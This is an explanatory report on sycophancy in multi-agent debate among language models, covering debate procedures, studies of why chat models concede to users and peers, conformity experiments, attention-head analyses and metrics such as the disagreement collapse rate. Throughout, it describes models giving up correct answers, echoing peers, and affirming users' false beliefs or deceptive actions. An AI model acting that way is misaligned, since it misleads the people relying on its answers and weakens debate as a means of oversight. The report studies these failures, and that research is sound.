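# Sycophancy in multi-agent debate, and whether models that push back make disagreement useful

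## What is multi-agent debate, and why does it need disagreement?

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers or arguments, and revise their own over one or more rounds. A language model is a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Each participant, or agent, is one instance of a language model with its own prompt (its instructions and question) and conversation history. The agents can all be copies of one model, and these copies often answer the same question differently because text generation usually involves some randomness.

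Multi-agent debate depends on agents challenging each other's errors. If one agent makes a calculation mistake and another does not, the debate gives them a chance to correct it. However, chat models often concede even when a peer has given them no good reason to. The agents can then all agree on a wrong answer even though one of them started with the right one.

### Preference training and sycophancy

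Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, then turn it into an assistant, partly through preference training, which uses judgements of which replies people or graders prefer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Crowd-workers compare several replies to one prompt and mark the one they like best. Developers use these labels to train a preference model, which scores replies. The assistant then generates replies, the preference model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the assistant towards replies that score highly. Some developers now use another model for some of the judgements. In either case, the score reflects what evaluators preferred, which is not always what is true.

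Sharma and colleagues call it sycophancy when a model seeks human approval in unwanted ways. In one of their examples, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020. The user objected without offering any evidence and asked whether it was sure. GPT-4 apologised and changed its answer to India.

Definitions of sycophancy vary beyond such clear cases. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) counted five ways researchers measure the behaviour, and noted that the ordinary word implies a flatterer with something to gain. In this report, sycophancy means agreeing with someone, mostly another agent, beyond what the evidence or the model's own reasoning supports, and the term doesn't imply a motive.

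Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, adapted the idea of sycophancy to debate by describing it separately for each role. A sycophantic debater abandons a correct answer to agree with a peer's incorrect one. The judge is the person or model that reads the arguments and gives the final answer. A sycophantic judge echoes a polished or confident argument and overlooks its errors.

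An agent can change its answer to match its peers without being sycophantic. If two peers reached the same answer independently, their agreement is some evidence for it, so switching may be reasonable. To judge whether a change was sycophantic, we need to know whether the reasons available to the agent justified it, and its first and last answers alone don't show that.

### Answer, exchange, revise, vote

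*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of debate with no judge, in which all agents have equal standing. It works as follows.

1. Each agent receives the question alone and writes out a solution.
2. A program copies the other agents' responses into each agent's conversation.
3. A new prompt asks each agent to treat those responses as additional information and to give an updated answer.
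4. The exchange and revision repeat for a fixed number of rounds. By then the agents usually agree; where they do not, the usual rule, according to Yao and colleagues, is a majority vote or some other way of combining the answers.

Models in a debate need to give their first answers independently, because otherwise their disagreement can disappear before the debate begins. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, found that when the second model saw the first model's opening answer, it generally adopted that answer, even where it would have answered differently alone.

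The revision prompt is also mild. The version for mathematics problems includes no instruction to look for faults in the other agents' solutions or to defend one's own. Du and colleagues called their agents relatively "agreeable" and suggested human-feedback training as a possible cause. They found that prompts that made agents more stubborn about their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers.

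Their main experiments used three copies of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and two rounds of debate. On the two mathematics tasks, they also reported a majority vote baseline, which takes the most common of several independent answers without discussion.

| Task (% correct) | One agent | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 67.0 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 77.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
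| Multiple-choice exam questions | 63.9 | not reported | 71.1 |
| Facts in biographies of computer scientists | 66.0 | not reported | 73.8 |

These results were striking in 2023, but the mathematics and exam tests had only a hundred questions each. Debate beat the vote by four points on grade-school mathematics, and the stated uncertainty on each figure was nearly as large. Later papers, including *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), cast doubt on whether this kind of debate beats methods that need less computation.

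In some of the transcripts, exchanging reasons leads to an answer that a vote on the opening answers could not have produced. In one, ChatGPT and Google's Bard had to work out how long a 200 GB download takes at 2 GB a minute if a forced 20-minute restart wipes out the first 40%. ChatGPT began with 120 minutes and Bard with 100. After reading Bard's attempt, ChatGPT added the 40 minutes lost, 20 for the restart and 100 for the full download to get 160.

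### Two debaters and a judge

In the peer procedure, disagreement arises by chance, when independent attempts happen to differ. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang and colleagues (2023) instead built disagreement into the models' roles. They argued that once a single model reviewing its own work has settled on an answer, further reflection yields no new thoughts, even if the answer is wrong. They called this problem "degeneration of thought".

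Their debate has an affirmative debater, a negative debater and a judge, all of them language models. Both debaters are told in a general prompt that they need not fully agree, since the aim is to find the correct answer. The affirmative debater speaks first, and the negative debater is then told that it disagrees with the affirmative debater's points and asked for its reasons and its own answer. This makes the negative debater a devil's advocate, an agent instructed to oppose a position whatever its own answer is.

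After each round, the judge decides whether the debate has produced a correct solution. If it has, the debate stops. Otherwise the debaters continue, up to a limit of three rounds, after which the judge must choose the best answer from the whole record.

One of their questions is about the average speed of a walker who climbs a hill at 1 metre per second and comes down at 3. The affirmative side averaged the two speeds and answered 2. The negative side objected that average speed is total distance divided by total time. For a hill of length *d*, the walk covers 2*d* and takes *d* + *d*/3 seconds, which gives 1.5 metres per second. The judge accepted this.

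The 200 questions in this test set all have a tempting wrong answer of that sort. GPT-3.5 answered 26% correctly on its own, 29.5% with a majority vote over several samples, and 37% with debate. GPT-4, a stronger model, reached 51% without debate. These results are evidence that debate helped GPT-3.5 on trick questions, but such questions favour a debater that always objects, because the first answer is usually wrong.

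### A better answer, or better supervision

Both of these procedures aim to improve the models' joint answer. An older paper, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), proposes debate as a form of supervision, so that people can train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each agent to maximise its own chance of winning.

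"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates this with two agents debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each agent has an incentive to expose flaws in the other's proposal, so the judge only has to assess the final point in the argument instead of comparing every possible destination.

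In principle, debate could even let a judge catch a lie about a count it could never carry out itself. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number, and how many lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. The range keeps halving until a single number remains, and the judge, which has only had to do some addition so far, checks whether that number is prime.

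Irving and colleagues base the scheme on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting, and their own experiment tested only an image classifier judging pictures of handwritten digits. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note that the original scheme also assumed an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, and they propose protocols that need far fewer.

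Conceding means something different in each kind of debate. When agents debate to reach a better joint answer, an agent should drop a mistaken view. In the contest that Irving and colleagues propose, an agent that switches its argument admits defeat. If Alice had responded to Bali by suddenly switching to Hawaii, Bob should have won. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that this is unnatural compared with human discussion, where both sides learn as they go. Unwarranted agreement is harmful in both kinds of debate, because it can make peers lose the right answer and it removes the objection that a judge was relying on.

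### One right agent among three

In one problem from the transcripts of Du and colleagues, someone writes a positive integer on each face of a cube and labels each corner with the product of the numbers on the three faces that meet there. The labels add up to 1001, and the task is to find the sum of the numbers on the faces.

The answer is 31. If we group the faces into three opposite pairs and add the numbers in each pair, the sum of the corner labels equals the product of the three pair sums. Since 1001 is 7 × 11 × 13, and no pair of positive integers can sum to 1, the pair sums must be 7, 11 and 13, which add up to 31.

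Three agents opened with 18, 1001 and 31. From there the debate could have gone in three ways.

The correct agent may persuade the others, as it did here when all three answered 31 in the second round. A vote over the opening answers would have been a three-way tie.

An agent may instead concede. Suppose the third agent had read the other two solutions and changed its answer to 18, and the second had done the same. The debate would then have ended with all the agents agreeing on a wrong answer, and anyone who saw only the final round would not have known that the right answer had come up.

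The third agent may instead keep its answer. If the first two agents settle on 18 while the third repeats 31, the debate ends in an unresolved disagreement, meaning that the agents still hold different answers. A majority vote then returns 18, even though the third agent is correct. A judge who reads the arguments could still find the right one.

Du and colleagues recorded a concession between two agents on another problem, in which Courtney reports a concert audience of 48, overstating the true figure by 20%. The first agent solved 1.2*x* = 48 and correctly got 40. The second took 20% off 48 and got 38.4. In the next round, the first agent called the other's solution incorrect, then calculated 48 × 0.8 = 38.4 in the same reply. Both agents finished at 38. An agent can therefore express disagreement while changing its answer, and neither shows which agent is right. Any evaluation of a debate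 has to record what the agent expressed, whether it changed its answer, and whether it ended up correct.

### Resisting and accepting

Agents should also be open to persuasion. In the cube debate, the agents reached the right answer only because two of them changed their answers. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues say a model should resist persuasion that would make its answer worse and accept persuasion that would make it better. They argue that earlier research had concentrated on resistance alone.

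Some arithmetic shows why both halves matter. Let *a* be the share of questions an agent gets right before the discussion. Let *h* be the share of those right answers that it abandons for wrong ones, and *c* the share of its wrong answers that it replaces with right ones. Its accuracy afterwards is

*a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

and the discussion has helped only if (1 − *a*)*c* is larger than *ah*. Consider an agent that starts at 77%, the single-agent score on grade-school mathematics in the table above, and suppose the discussion repairs half of its errors. That is a gain of 11.5 points. Dropping just 15% of its right answers would cancel the whole gain, because it has so many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. The better the agent, the more an unwarranted concession costs relative to a useful one.

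Constant refusal sets both *h* and *c* to zero. If every agent behaves this way, the debate reduces to a majority vote over the opening answers but uses more computation. Constant agreement is no better, because two agents that always adopt each other's answer just swap answers every round, and a single compliant agent is exactly as accurate as the peer it copies. Liang and colleagues saw some evidence of this in 2023 when they varied how strongly their prompts demanded disagreement. Some pressure to disagree helped, but telling debaters to disagree on every point did not give the best results. The researchers suspected that the debaters had started arguing to win.

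A useful agent therefore has to respond to arguments according to their quality, without knowing the correct answer. In the cube debate, the agent that first answered 18 read one argument for 1001 and one for 31, and only the reasoning behind 31 could justify switching to it.

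## Why do chat models give in to one another?

In a later attempt to replicate Du and colleagues' biography task, two models each wrote a biography of a famous scientist, read the other's version, and then mostly copied it, so there was hardly any debate. The person running the replication guessed that preference training had made the models too agreeable, as Du and colleagues had also suspected.

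The transcripts alone can't confirm this. Each model was instructed to revise its biography in light of the other one, so some of the copying was compliance. A second biography also usually contains facts that the first leaves out, and borrowing them can be an improvement. It is unclear whether the copying did harm, because the accuracy scores varied widely with the version of the model that graded the biographies.

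Chat models may give in to one another because of preference training. For this explanation to be right, preference training has to make models defer to users, and that deference has to extend to other agents. It also has to explain why models copy each other's answers better than several other causes that could produce the same transcript.

### What preference training rewards

Sharma and colleagues found that both people and preference models give higher ratings to replies that affirm the user's view. Training on those ratings rewards agreement, even with mistakes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when the users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. Training on users' positive feedback to such replies can make later versions affirm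 users even more.

Comparing a model before and after chat training is a more direct test. *MTI* (2026), a study that scores models' behavioural tendencies, gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 a compliance score of 0.00 and the chat version 0.50. This fits the guess, but the result covers only one pair of models. Chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions, which alone could raise its compliance score.

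Further training can also make a model less sycophantic. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta built from the same base model with newer chat training. Llama 3.1 agreed with users' false beliefs 39% of the time, and Llama 3.3 did so 3.5% of the time. But the preference training that turned Mistral 7B into Zephyr 7B made sycophancy 3.6 times as common. Whether preference training raises or lowers sycophancy presumably depends on which replies the training data favours.

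Current models differ just as widely. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions along with a suggestion that contradicted the model's own answer. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78%. Half of the suggestions were correct, so these figures mix sycophancy with useful correction. When the same suggestion came from a trustworthy source, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5, so a model can look less sycophantic just because it changes its answers less in general.

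### A peer in the user's place

A chat model reads a conversation as turns from a user and an assistant. The format usually has no turn for a fellow agent, so debate programs often put the peers' answers in the user's turn. In *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026), the program adds a list of the other agents' verdicts to the end of the user's message. The debate prompts in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also use the user's turn to ask an agent to review its peers' answers. A model that has learned to please users could therefore treat a peer's opinion as if the user held it.

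Shapira and colleagues took questions that four current models answered correctly and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer, varying only who made the claim. Experts, reference works and lookup tools changed the models' answers far more often than the user did, though the user had more influence than a neutral third party. This suggests that sycophancy towards the user doesn't fully explain why models give in. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source.

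The models were also told either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases, which suggests that the models weren't tailoring their answers to please the reader. Preference training could still have caused the habit, since a tendency that raters rewarded may persist when the user can't see the answer.

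Other agents also seem to get less deference than people do. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that models gave more weight to beliefs attributed to human experts than to those attributed to other language models. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran debates among three copies of the same model, repeating the experiment with three small open models. They swapped the labels on two responses, so that a peer's text appeared as the agent's own earlier response. The new label multiplied the odds of that text's answer, relative to the competing answer, by 2.1 to 3.7, whereas simple deference to peers should have lowered them.

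Models can also defer to a group even if they rarely defer to users. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 92% of simulated social situations, although in Pandey's tests it agreed with users' false beliefs only 3.5% of the time. The gap is hard to interpret because the simulations used workplace and school scenarios, while Pandey's tests used trivia questions. GPT-4o-mini, the least capable model in the simulations, conformed least, at 64%. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* attributes such differences to training methods, although it compared finished models and did not vary their training.

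### Answers that change anyway

An agent may change its answer in the second round just because it was asked again. Repeating the question without showing the agent its peers' answers would test this.

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five agents, all copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They selected 1,040 multiple-choice questions on which the agents initially disagreed, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered again in three separate conditions: seeing nothing from its peers, seeing only their answers, and seeing their answers and reasoning.

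When agents reconsidered alone, 37% of their answers changed. Showing them their peers' answers raised this to 47%, and adding the peers' reasoning raised it to 51%. A researcher who ran only the last condition might have attributed all of these changes to the debate. Of the answers that agents kept when reconsidering alone, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer once the agent saw what its peers had chosen, which is a much better estimate of the peers' influence.

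Of those 960 switches, 349 replaced a wrong answer with a right one, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 exchanged one wrong answer for another. Individual agents were right on 46% of these questions after seeing their peers' reasoning, compared with 42% after reconsidering alone. But the majority vote over the full set of 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time in both cases.

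Models differ widely in how often they change their answers when no peers are involved. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. The prompt's wording also affects the rate. In a separate test on difficult science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when neutrally asked to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. Being told to reconsider implies that something is wrong, so some of these changes may be deference to whoever is asking.

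### Following the majority

Conformity means moving towards the majority answer because it is the majority answer. A single peer is enough for sycophancy, whereas conformity should become stronger as more peers agree, even if they add no new arguments. We can therefore tell sycophancy and conformity apart by varying how many peers give the same answer.

Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o answers from four peers and controlled how many were right. With no correct peer, the model answered 5.6% of the questions correctly. One correct peer raised this to 14.0%, two to 61.2% and three to 89.2%. The number of peers on each side mattered, but making the group bigger may do little. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it tested conformed, but ten other participants often had no more influence than five, and sometimes less. The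 models also accepted wrong answers much more often when those answers were close to their own.

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) also varied the group's history. In its benchmark, BenchForm, the other agents answer before the model under test. In some runs, those agents had proved reliable or unreliable in earlier discussions. The table gives three models' accuracy on questions about cause and effect.

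| What the other agents do (% correct) | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other agents | 60.0 | 64.4 | 65.6 |
| Give right answers | 100.0 | 52.5 | 81.3 |
| Give wrong answers | 0.6 | 73.8 | 48.1 |
| Give wrong answers after a history of right ones | 18.8 | 46.9 | 48.1 |
| Give right answers after a history of wrong ones | 80.0 | 15.0 | 58.1 |

Qwen2 7B followed the others almost everywhere, as conformity predicts. Llama 3 70B was more accurate when the others were wrong than when they were right, so it seems to have tended to disagree with the group. If the group had a good track record, Llama followed it into more errors, and if the group had a bad one, Llama rejected answers that were now correct. Its reaction depended on what it had seen of the group, which a simple pull towards the majority can't explain.

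*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that asking models to reason step by step before answering reduced their conformity to a unanimous majority from 13.3% to 6.7%. Each model conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for it. Some of this conformity may be sensible, because a model is less likely to get a hard task right on its own.

### Learning from a peer

An agent that changes its answer in a debate isn't necessarily being sycophantic, because another agent's answer is evidence and a good argument is stronger evidence. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) makes this distinction in defining one form of sycophancy. A model panders when its support for a factual claim follows the user's apparent stance more than any new evidence from the user justifies. Applying this definition to debate means checking whether an agent responds to the quality of the evidence. A reasonable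 agent should follow reliable peers more than unreliable ones and ignore text that contains no argument.

The three models that Batra and colleagues tested passed the first of these checks. They described a peer as either a professor or an ordinary member of the public, and gave it a strong, poor or unknown track record. Changing a poor record to a strong one multiplied the odds that the agent chose the peer's answer over its own by 1.8, 2.4 and 6.7 in the three models. Changing the member of the public to a professor had a much smaller effect, with factors of 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description.

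The results of the second check depend on the model. Hao and colleagues picked 500 cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead and showed it a wrong answer from one peer. They presented that answer in four ways and gave the same material to two other models.

| Peer's message (% adopting the wrong answer) | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
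| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| The answer and general text that solves nothing | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| The answer and plausible wrong reasoning | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

GPT-4o gave in more often when the answer came with irrelevant text. That is hard to defend as learning from evidence, although the extra length alone may have had an effect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave in less often when the same text was added. All three models gave in most often to plausible but wrong reasoning. It is less clear that this was sycophancy, because an agent that can't find the flaw in an argument may have made an honest mistake.

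We can't settle the question by reading an agent's explanation for its switch, because much of that reasoning may come after the choice it appears to explain. Batra and colleagues forced agents to answer right after reading their peers' messages, before they could write any reasoning. For 65% of the answers that changed in debates among copies of Qwen3.5-9B, the forced answer already matched the agent's eventual one. The figure was 22% when the agents reconsidered without peers. The other two models showed smaller gaps in the same direction, from 35% without peers to 52% in debate for one and from 13% to 49% for the other.

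Agents can also sound very agreeable without giving in. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of current models, including versions of GPT-5.6, debate 50 political and social questions. Under friendly instructions, the models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of their replies, depending on the group, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet in every group, at least 92% of the final choices were the same as the initial ones. The questions had no correct answers, so the result may not carry over to mathematics.

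### Copies that share mistakes

Copies of one model can also agree on a wrong answer because they all make the same mistake. If their answers matched before the exchange, none of them gave in. If the answers matched only afterward, we need to compare the debate with a run in which the same agents reconsider separately, to see whether the exchange caused the agreement.

Batra and colleagues made this comparison using the correlation *ρ* between the agents' successes and failures. They converted it into a number of effectively independent voters:

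*n* = 3 / (1 + 2*ρ*)

Three agents count as three voters if their errors are unrelated, but as only one if they are always right or wrong together. On questions where the copies had initially disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left them equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 voters, compared with between 1.70 and 2.10 after twelve rounds of separate reflection. The correlation between their errors, *ρ*, was at least 0.9 with communication and between 0.2 and 0.4 without it.

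Shared weaknesses account for some of the agents' lost independence, and reading one another's messages accounts for most of the rest. This measure of independence doesn't separate good persuasion from bad, because agents that all move to the right answer also become correlated. Two copies of a model that agree provide less evidence than two independent sources, so an agent that treats them as independent will give in too easily.

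### Endorsing a claim the agent rejects on its own

A concession looks most like sycophancy when the agent had a different answer before it came under pressure. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) therefore sorts each trial by whether the model was right without pressure and whether it kept its answer under pressure. A model that gives up a correct answer has yielded even though it could answer the question, while one that gives up a wrong answer may not have known enough to resist.

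Kasprova and colleagues applied a similar idea to a group discussion among six open models. Two were from the Llama family and four from the Qwen family, with between 3 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). In each discussion, a simulated user claimed that a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question was right. Over five rounds, the models judged whether the user was correct, first independently and then after seeing each other's verdicts.

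The researchers used three measures of sycophancy:

- Agreement rate is the share of all questions on which the agent endorses the user's wrong claim.
- Stance-change sycophancy is the same share, counted only over questions where the agent chose a different answer from the user's when asked neutrally.
- Confident sycophancy covers those same questions but averages the probability that the agent assigns to endorsing the claim.

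Suppose an agent chooses the same wrong answer as the user on 20 of 100 questions and endorses the user's claim on all 20. It also endorses the claim on 8 of the other 80. Its agreement rate is 28%, but its stance-change sycophancy is only 10% (8 of 80), because that measure leaves out the 20 questions where the agent made the same mistake as the user.

Stance-change sycophancy was rare when the agents answered alone, and it was zero for most combinations of model and subject. Qwen 14B was the most prone to it, while Qwen 32B was near zero throughout. But accuracy fell over the rounds of an ordinary discussion, which suggests that the agents passed the user's mistake on to one another.

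Kasprova and colleagues then told each agent how sycophantic its peers were. They scored the models on 250 practice questions and turned the scores into four labels, from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic". On 250 new questions, showing agents these labels raised the accuracy of the final majority answer by 10.5 percentage points and the smallest Llama model's accuracy by 22 points. The simplest scores, from models answering alone, worked best. On 15 other subjects, the gain was 14 points. Kasprova and colleagues also report on a poster that sycophancy across the group fell by 8.8%.

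The labels also changed which agents had influence. When the smaller Llama changed its answer in ordinary discussions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama accounted for 21% of the influence. With the labels, this fell to 10% and the Qwen models' share grew.

The user in these experiments was always wrong, however, so an agent that rejected every claim would have scored 100%. The prompt explained the labels by citing past cases in which users had been wrong, which may have made the agents more suspicious of the user regardless of the labels. Random labels with the same explanation also generally reduced sycophancy, though by less than the real ones. The real labels therefore seem to have helped, but a test with users who are sometimes right would show whether the agents had become more discerning or just more sceptical.

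These tests measure deference to the user, as the researchers point out, and peers matter mainly because that deference can spread through them. The neutral test also asked models to choose one of four options, while the discussion asked them to judge a claim. No version presented the same claim without a user supporting it, so some of the measured sycophancy could come from the change in wording.

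### What happens inside the model

If an agent endorses a claim that it rejects when working alone, its behaviour doesn't show whether it still detects the mistake internally. Pandey looked for an answer in the attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one part of the text to another and number in the thousands in large models.

Pandey ranked attention heads by how differently they behaved when a user stated a wrong opinion and when a user stated a right one. Pandey then ranked them by how differently they behaved on true and false statements with different content and no user. In twelve open models, between 40% and 87% of the highest-ranked heads appeared on both lists. Many of the heads that respond to false statements in general therefore also respond when a user is wrong.

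Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, raised its sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements only went from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore seem to help the model resist a mistaken user, though it can judge facts without them. Pandey concludes that when these models give in, they detect the error but agree anyway.

Preference training, the suspected cause of sycophancy, appears to change how strongly a model acts on a signal that was already there. In a base model with no chat training, 7 of the top 15 heads were already on both lists, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Sycophancy fell about tenfold between Llama 3.1 and 3.3, but the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72.

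Results from Shapira and colleagues complicate the idea that a sycophantic model overrides what it knows to please someone. In two open models, they set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophancy. The models became less sycophantic, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. About a third of those weights also turned up in a separate search for weights that support learning from reliable sources. A model with no special tendency to flatter could register that a claim looks false and still treat it as stronger evidence than it is. Hao and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in behaviour when they prompted independent thinking in the agents most likely to switch answers. Helpful and harmful switches both became rarer, and accuracy did not measurably improve.

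Pandey's evidence has other limits. "Registering" an error here means a measurable difference in the model's internal activity, and Pandey doesn't claim that the model knows or intends anything. Silencing the shared heads did not have the same clear effect in the 70-billion-parameter models, probably because other components can compensate. Pandey tested only open models, and every test of sycophancy used a single message from a user, so we still don't know whether the same heads respond when the false claim comes from another agent.

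## How often does giving in cost a correct answer?

Published figures for how often a debate loses a correct answer range from under 1% to over 86%. Models differ in how readily they give in, but much of the gap comes from what researchers count. Some count the individual agents that abandon a correct answer, while others count the groups that finish with a wrong one. They also divide by different totals, such as all debates or only those that began with a disagreement.

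### Three measures of giving in

Yao and colleagues follow the group. After each round, they put the debate in one of four states:

- Positive agreement (PA): all the agents give the right answer.
- Negative agreement (NA): all the agents give the same wrong answer.
- Positive disagreement (PD): the agents differ, and at least one is right.
- Negative disagreement (ND): the agents differ, and all are wrong.

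When a debate starts in positive disagreement, the right answer is already there and the agents only have to settle on it. The disagreement collapse rate (DCR) is the share of these debates that don't finish in positive agreement. For a debate of five rounds, it is

DCR = |(NA₅ ∪ ND₅ ∪ PD₅) ∩ PD₀| / |PD₀|

where PD₀ is the set of debates that start in positive disagreement, the 5 marks the state after the last round, and the bars mean "number of". Suppose 40 debates start in positive disagreement. If 25 end with everyone right, 9 with everyone wrong and 6 still split, the DCR is 15/40, or 37.5%.

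The negative agreement rate (NAR) is meant to measure how often an individual agent abandons a right answer during a disagreement. The printed formula compares one round, *r*, with the next:

NAR = |(NAᵣ₊₁ ∪ NDᵣ₊₁) ∩ PDᵣ| / |PDᵣ|

Taken literally, the formula still describes the group, because it counts the disagreements that lead to a round in which no agent is right. If two of three agents are right and one of them gives in, the formula doesn't count that agent's lost correct answer. The accompanying description refers to a target agent, so Yao and colleagues presumably calculated the rate separately for each agent.

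The sycophancy score (SS) is about how an agent changes its answer. After each disagreement, another language model, GPT-5-mini, reads the dialogue and rates the agent's new reply from 0 for independent reasoning to 100 for a pure echo of its peers. If *b*(*n*, *r*) is the rating of how far the agent echoed peer *n* after round *r*, then

SS = (1/*RN*) Σ *b*(*n*, *r*)

where the sum runs over all *N* peers and all *R* rounds.

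### Qwen and Llama left to themselves

Yao and colleagues ran debates in groups of two and three agents, using two open models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They first told the agents only to analyse the question and choose the best answer, and later varied how agreeable the prompts told them to be. The questions came from two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro for difficult academic subjects and CommonsenseQA for everyday knowledge. For mixed groups, the table gives the better model's score as the single-agent figure.

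| Agents | MMLU-Pro: one agent (%) | MMLU-Pro: debate (%) | MMLU-Pro: DCR (%) | CommonsenseQA: one agent (%) | CommonsenseQA: debate (%) | CommonsenseQA: DCR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Qwen | 66.46 | 66.60 | 62.67 | 85.50 | 83.62 | 81.71 |
| 2 Llama | 62.90 | 62.00 | 62.14 | 85.01 | 83.70 | 86.36 |
| 1 Qwen, 1 Llama | 66.46 | 65.80 | 55.31 | 85.50 | 81.00 | 80.41 |
| 3 Qwen | 66.46 | 72.10 | 31.66 | 85.50 | 85.59 | 43.36 |
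| 3 Llama | 62.90 | 65.20 | 36.62 | 85.01 | 84.52 | 49.35 |
| 2 Qwen, 1 Llama | 66.46 | 73.00 | 27.46 | 85.50 | 85.91 | 43.32 |
| 1 Qwen, 2 Llama | 66.46 | 70.40 | 33.33 | 85.50 | 84.93 | 51.57 |

On CommonsenseQA, five of the seven groups did worse than a single agent, and the other two gained less than half a point. When two Llama agents disagreed and one was right, both ended up with the right answer less than 14% of the time. Groups of three did better on MMLU-Pro, but a vote among three separate answers might have produced some of that gain without any debate.

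The DCR was much lower in groups of three than in pairs, and Yao and colleagues concluded that a third agent makes a group more resistant to sycophancy. But when two agents disagree, at most one can be right, whereas a group of three may start with two right agents and only one to persuade. The DCR could therefore be lower in groups of three even if each agent gave in just as easily.

Adding a judge affects the measure similarly. With Qwen3-32B as judge, the DCR for two Llama agents on CommonsenseQA fell from 86.36% to 41.18%. The judge had to choose one of the agents' answers, so no debate could end in a split. A judge that picked at random between a right and a wrong answer would score about 50%.

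### What a high DCR can mean

DCR gives the same score to complete stubbornness and complete compliance, because it counts an unresolved disagreement as a failure. Two agents that never concede would have a DCR of 100%, since every debate that began with one right and one wrong agent would end that way. Two agents that swap answers every round would also score 100%, because they never agree.

Between these extremes, giving in more often can lower the DCR. Suppose one of two agents starts out right and, in each of five rounds, each agent has a fixed chance of adopting the other's answer, regardless of the arguments. They agree once exactly one of them switches, and they are equally likely to settle on the right or the wrong answer. The DCR is about 69% if the chance of switching is 10% per round, but falls to about 52% if the chance is 50%. The two-agent scores on MMLU-Pro, between 55% and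 63%, are within the range that such random switching could produce.

Overall accuracy can also fall only slightly when the DCR is high. On CommonsenseQA, the two Llama agents had a DCR of 86.36%, but their accuracy was only 1.3 points below that of a single Llama, probably because there were few questions on which exactly one agent was right at first. The agents' average accuracy on such questions is 50% before the debate. Both end up right on 13.6% of them, so if we count every other outcome as wrong, accuracy on them falls by 36.4 points. An overall loss of 1.3 points then implies that these questions made up about 4% of the total, provided the debate changed little elsewhere. On MMLU-Pro, where the DCR was 62%, Yao and colleagues report that two agents failed to settle their disagreement correctly in about 10% of cases, which is presumably a share of all debates.

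The main evidence that sycophancy caused the failures is a correlation. Across the CommonsenseQA debates, the NAR and the sycophancy score had a correlation of 0.902, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Yao and colleagues concluded that agents that abandon right answers tend to do so through superficial agreement. For judges, the correlation between DCR and the sycophancy score was weaker, at 0.639.

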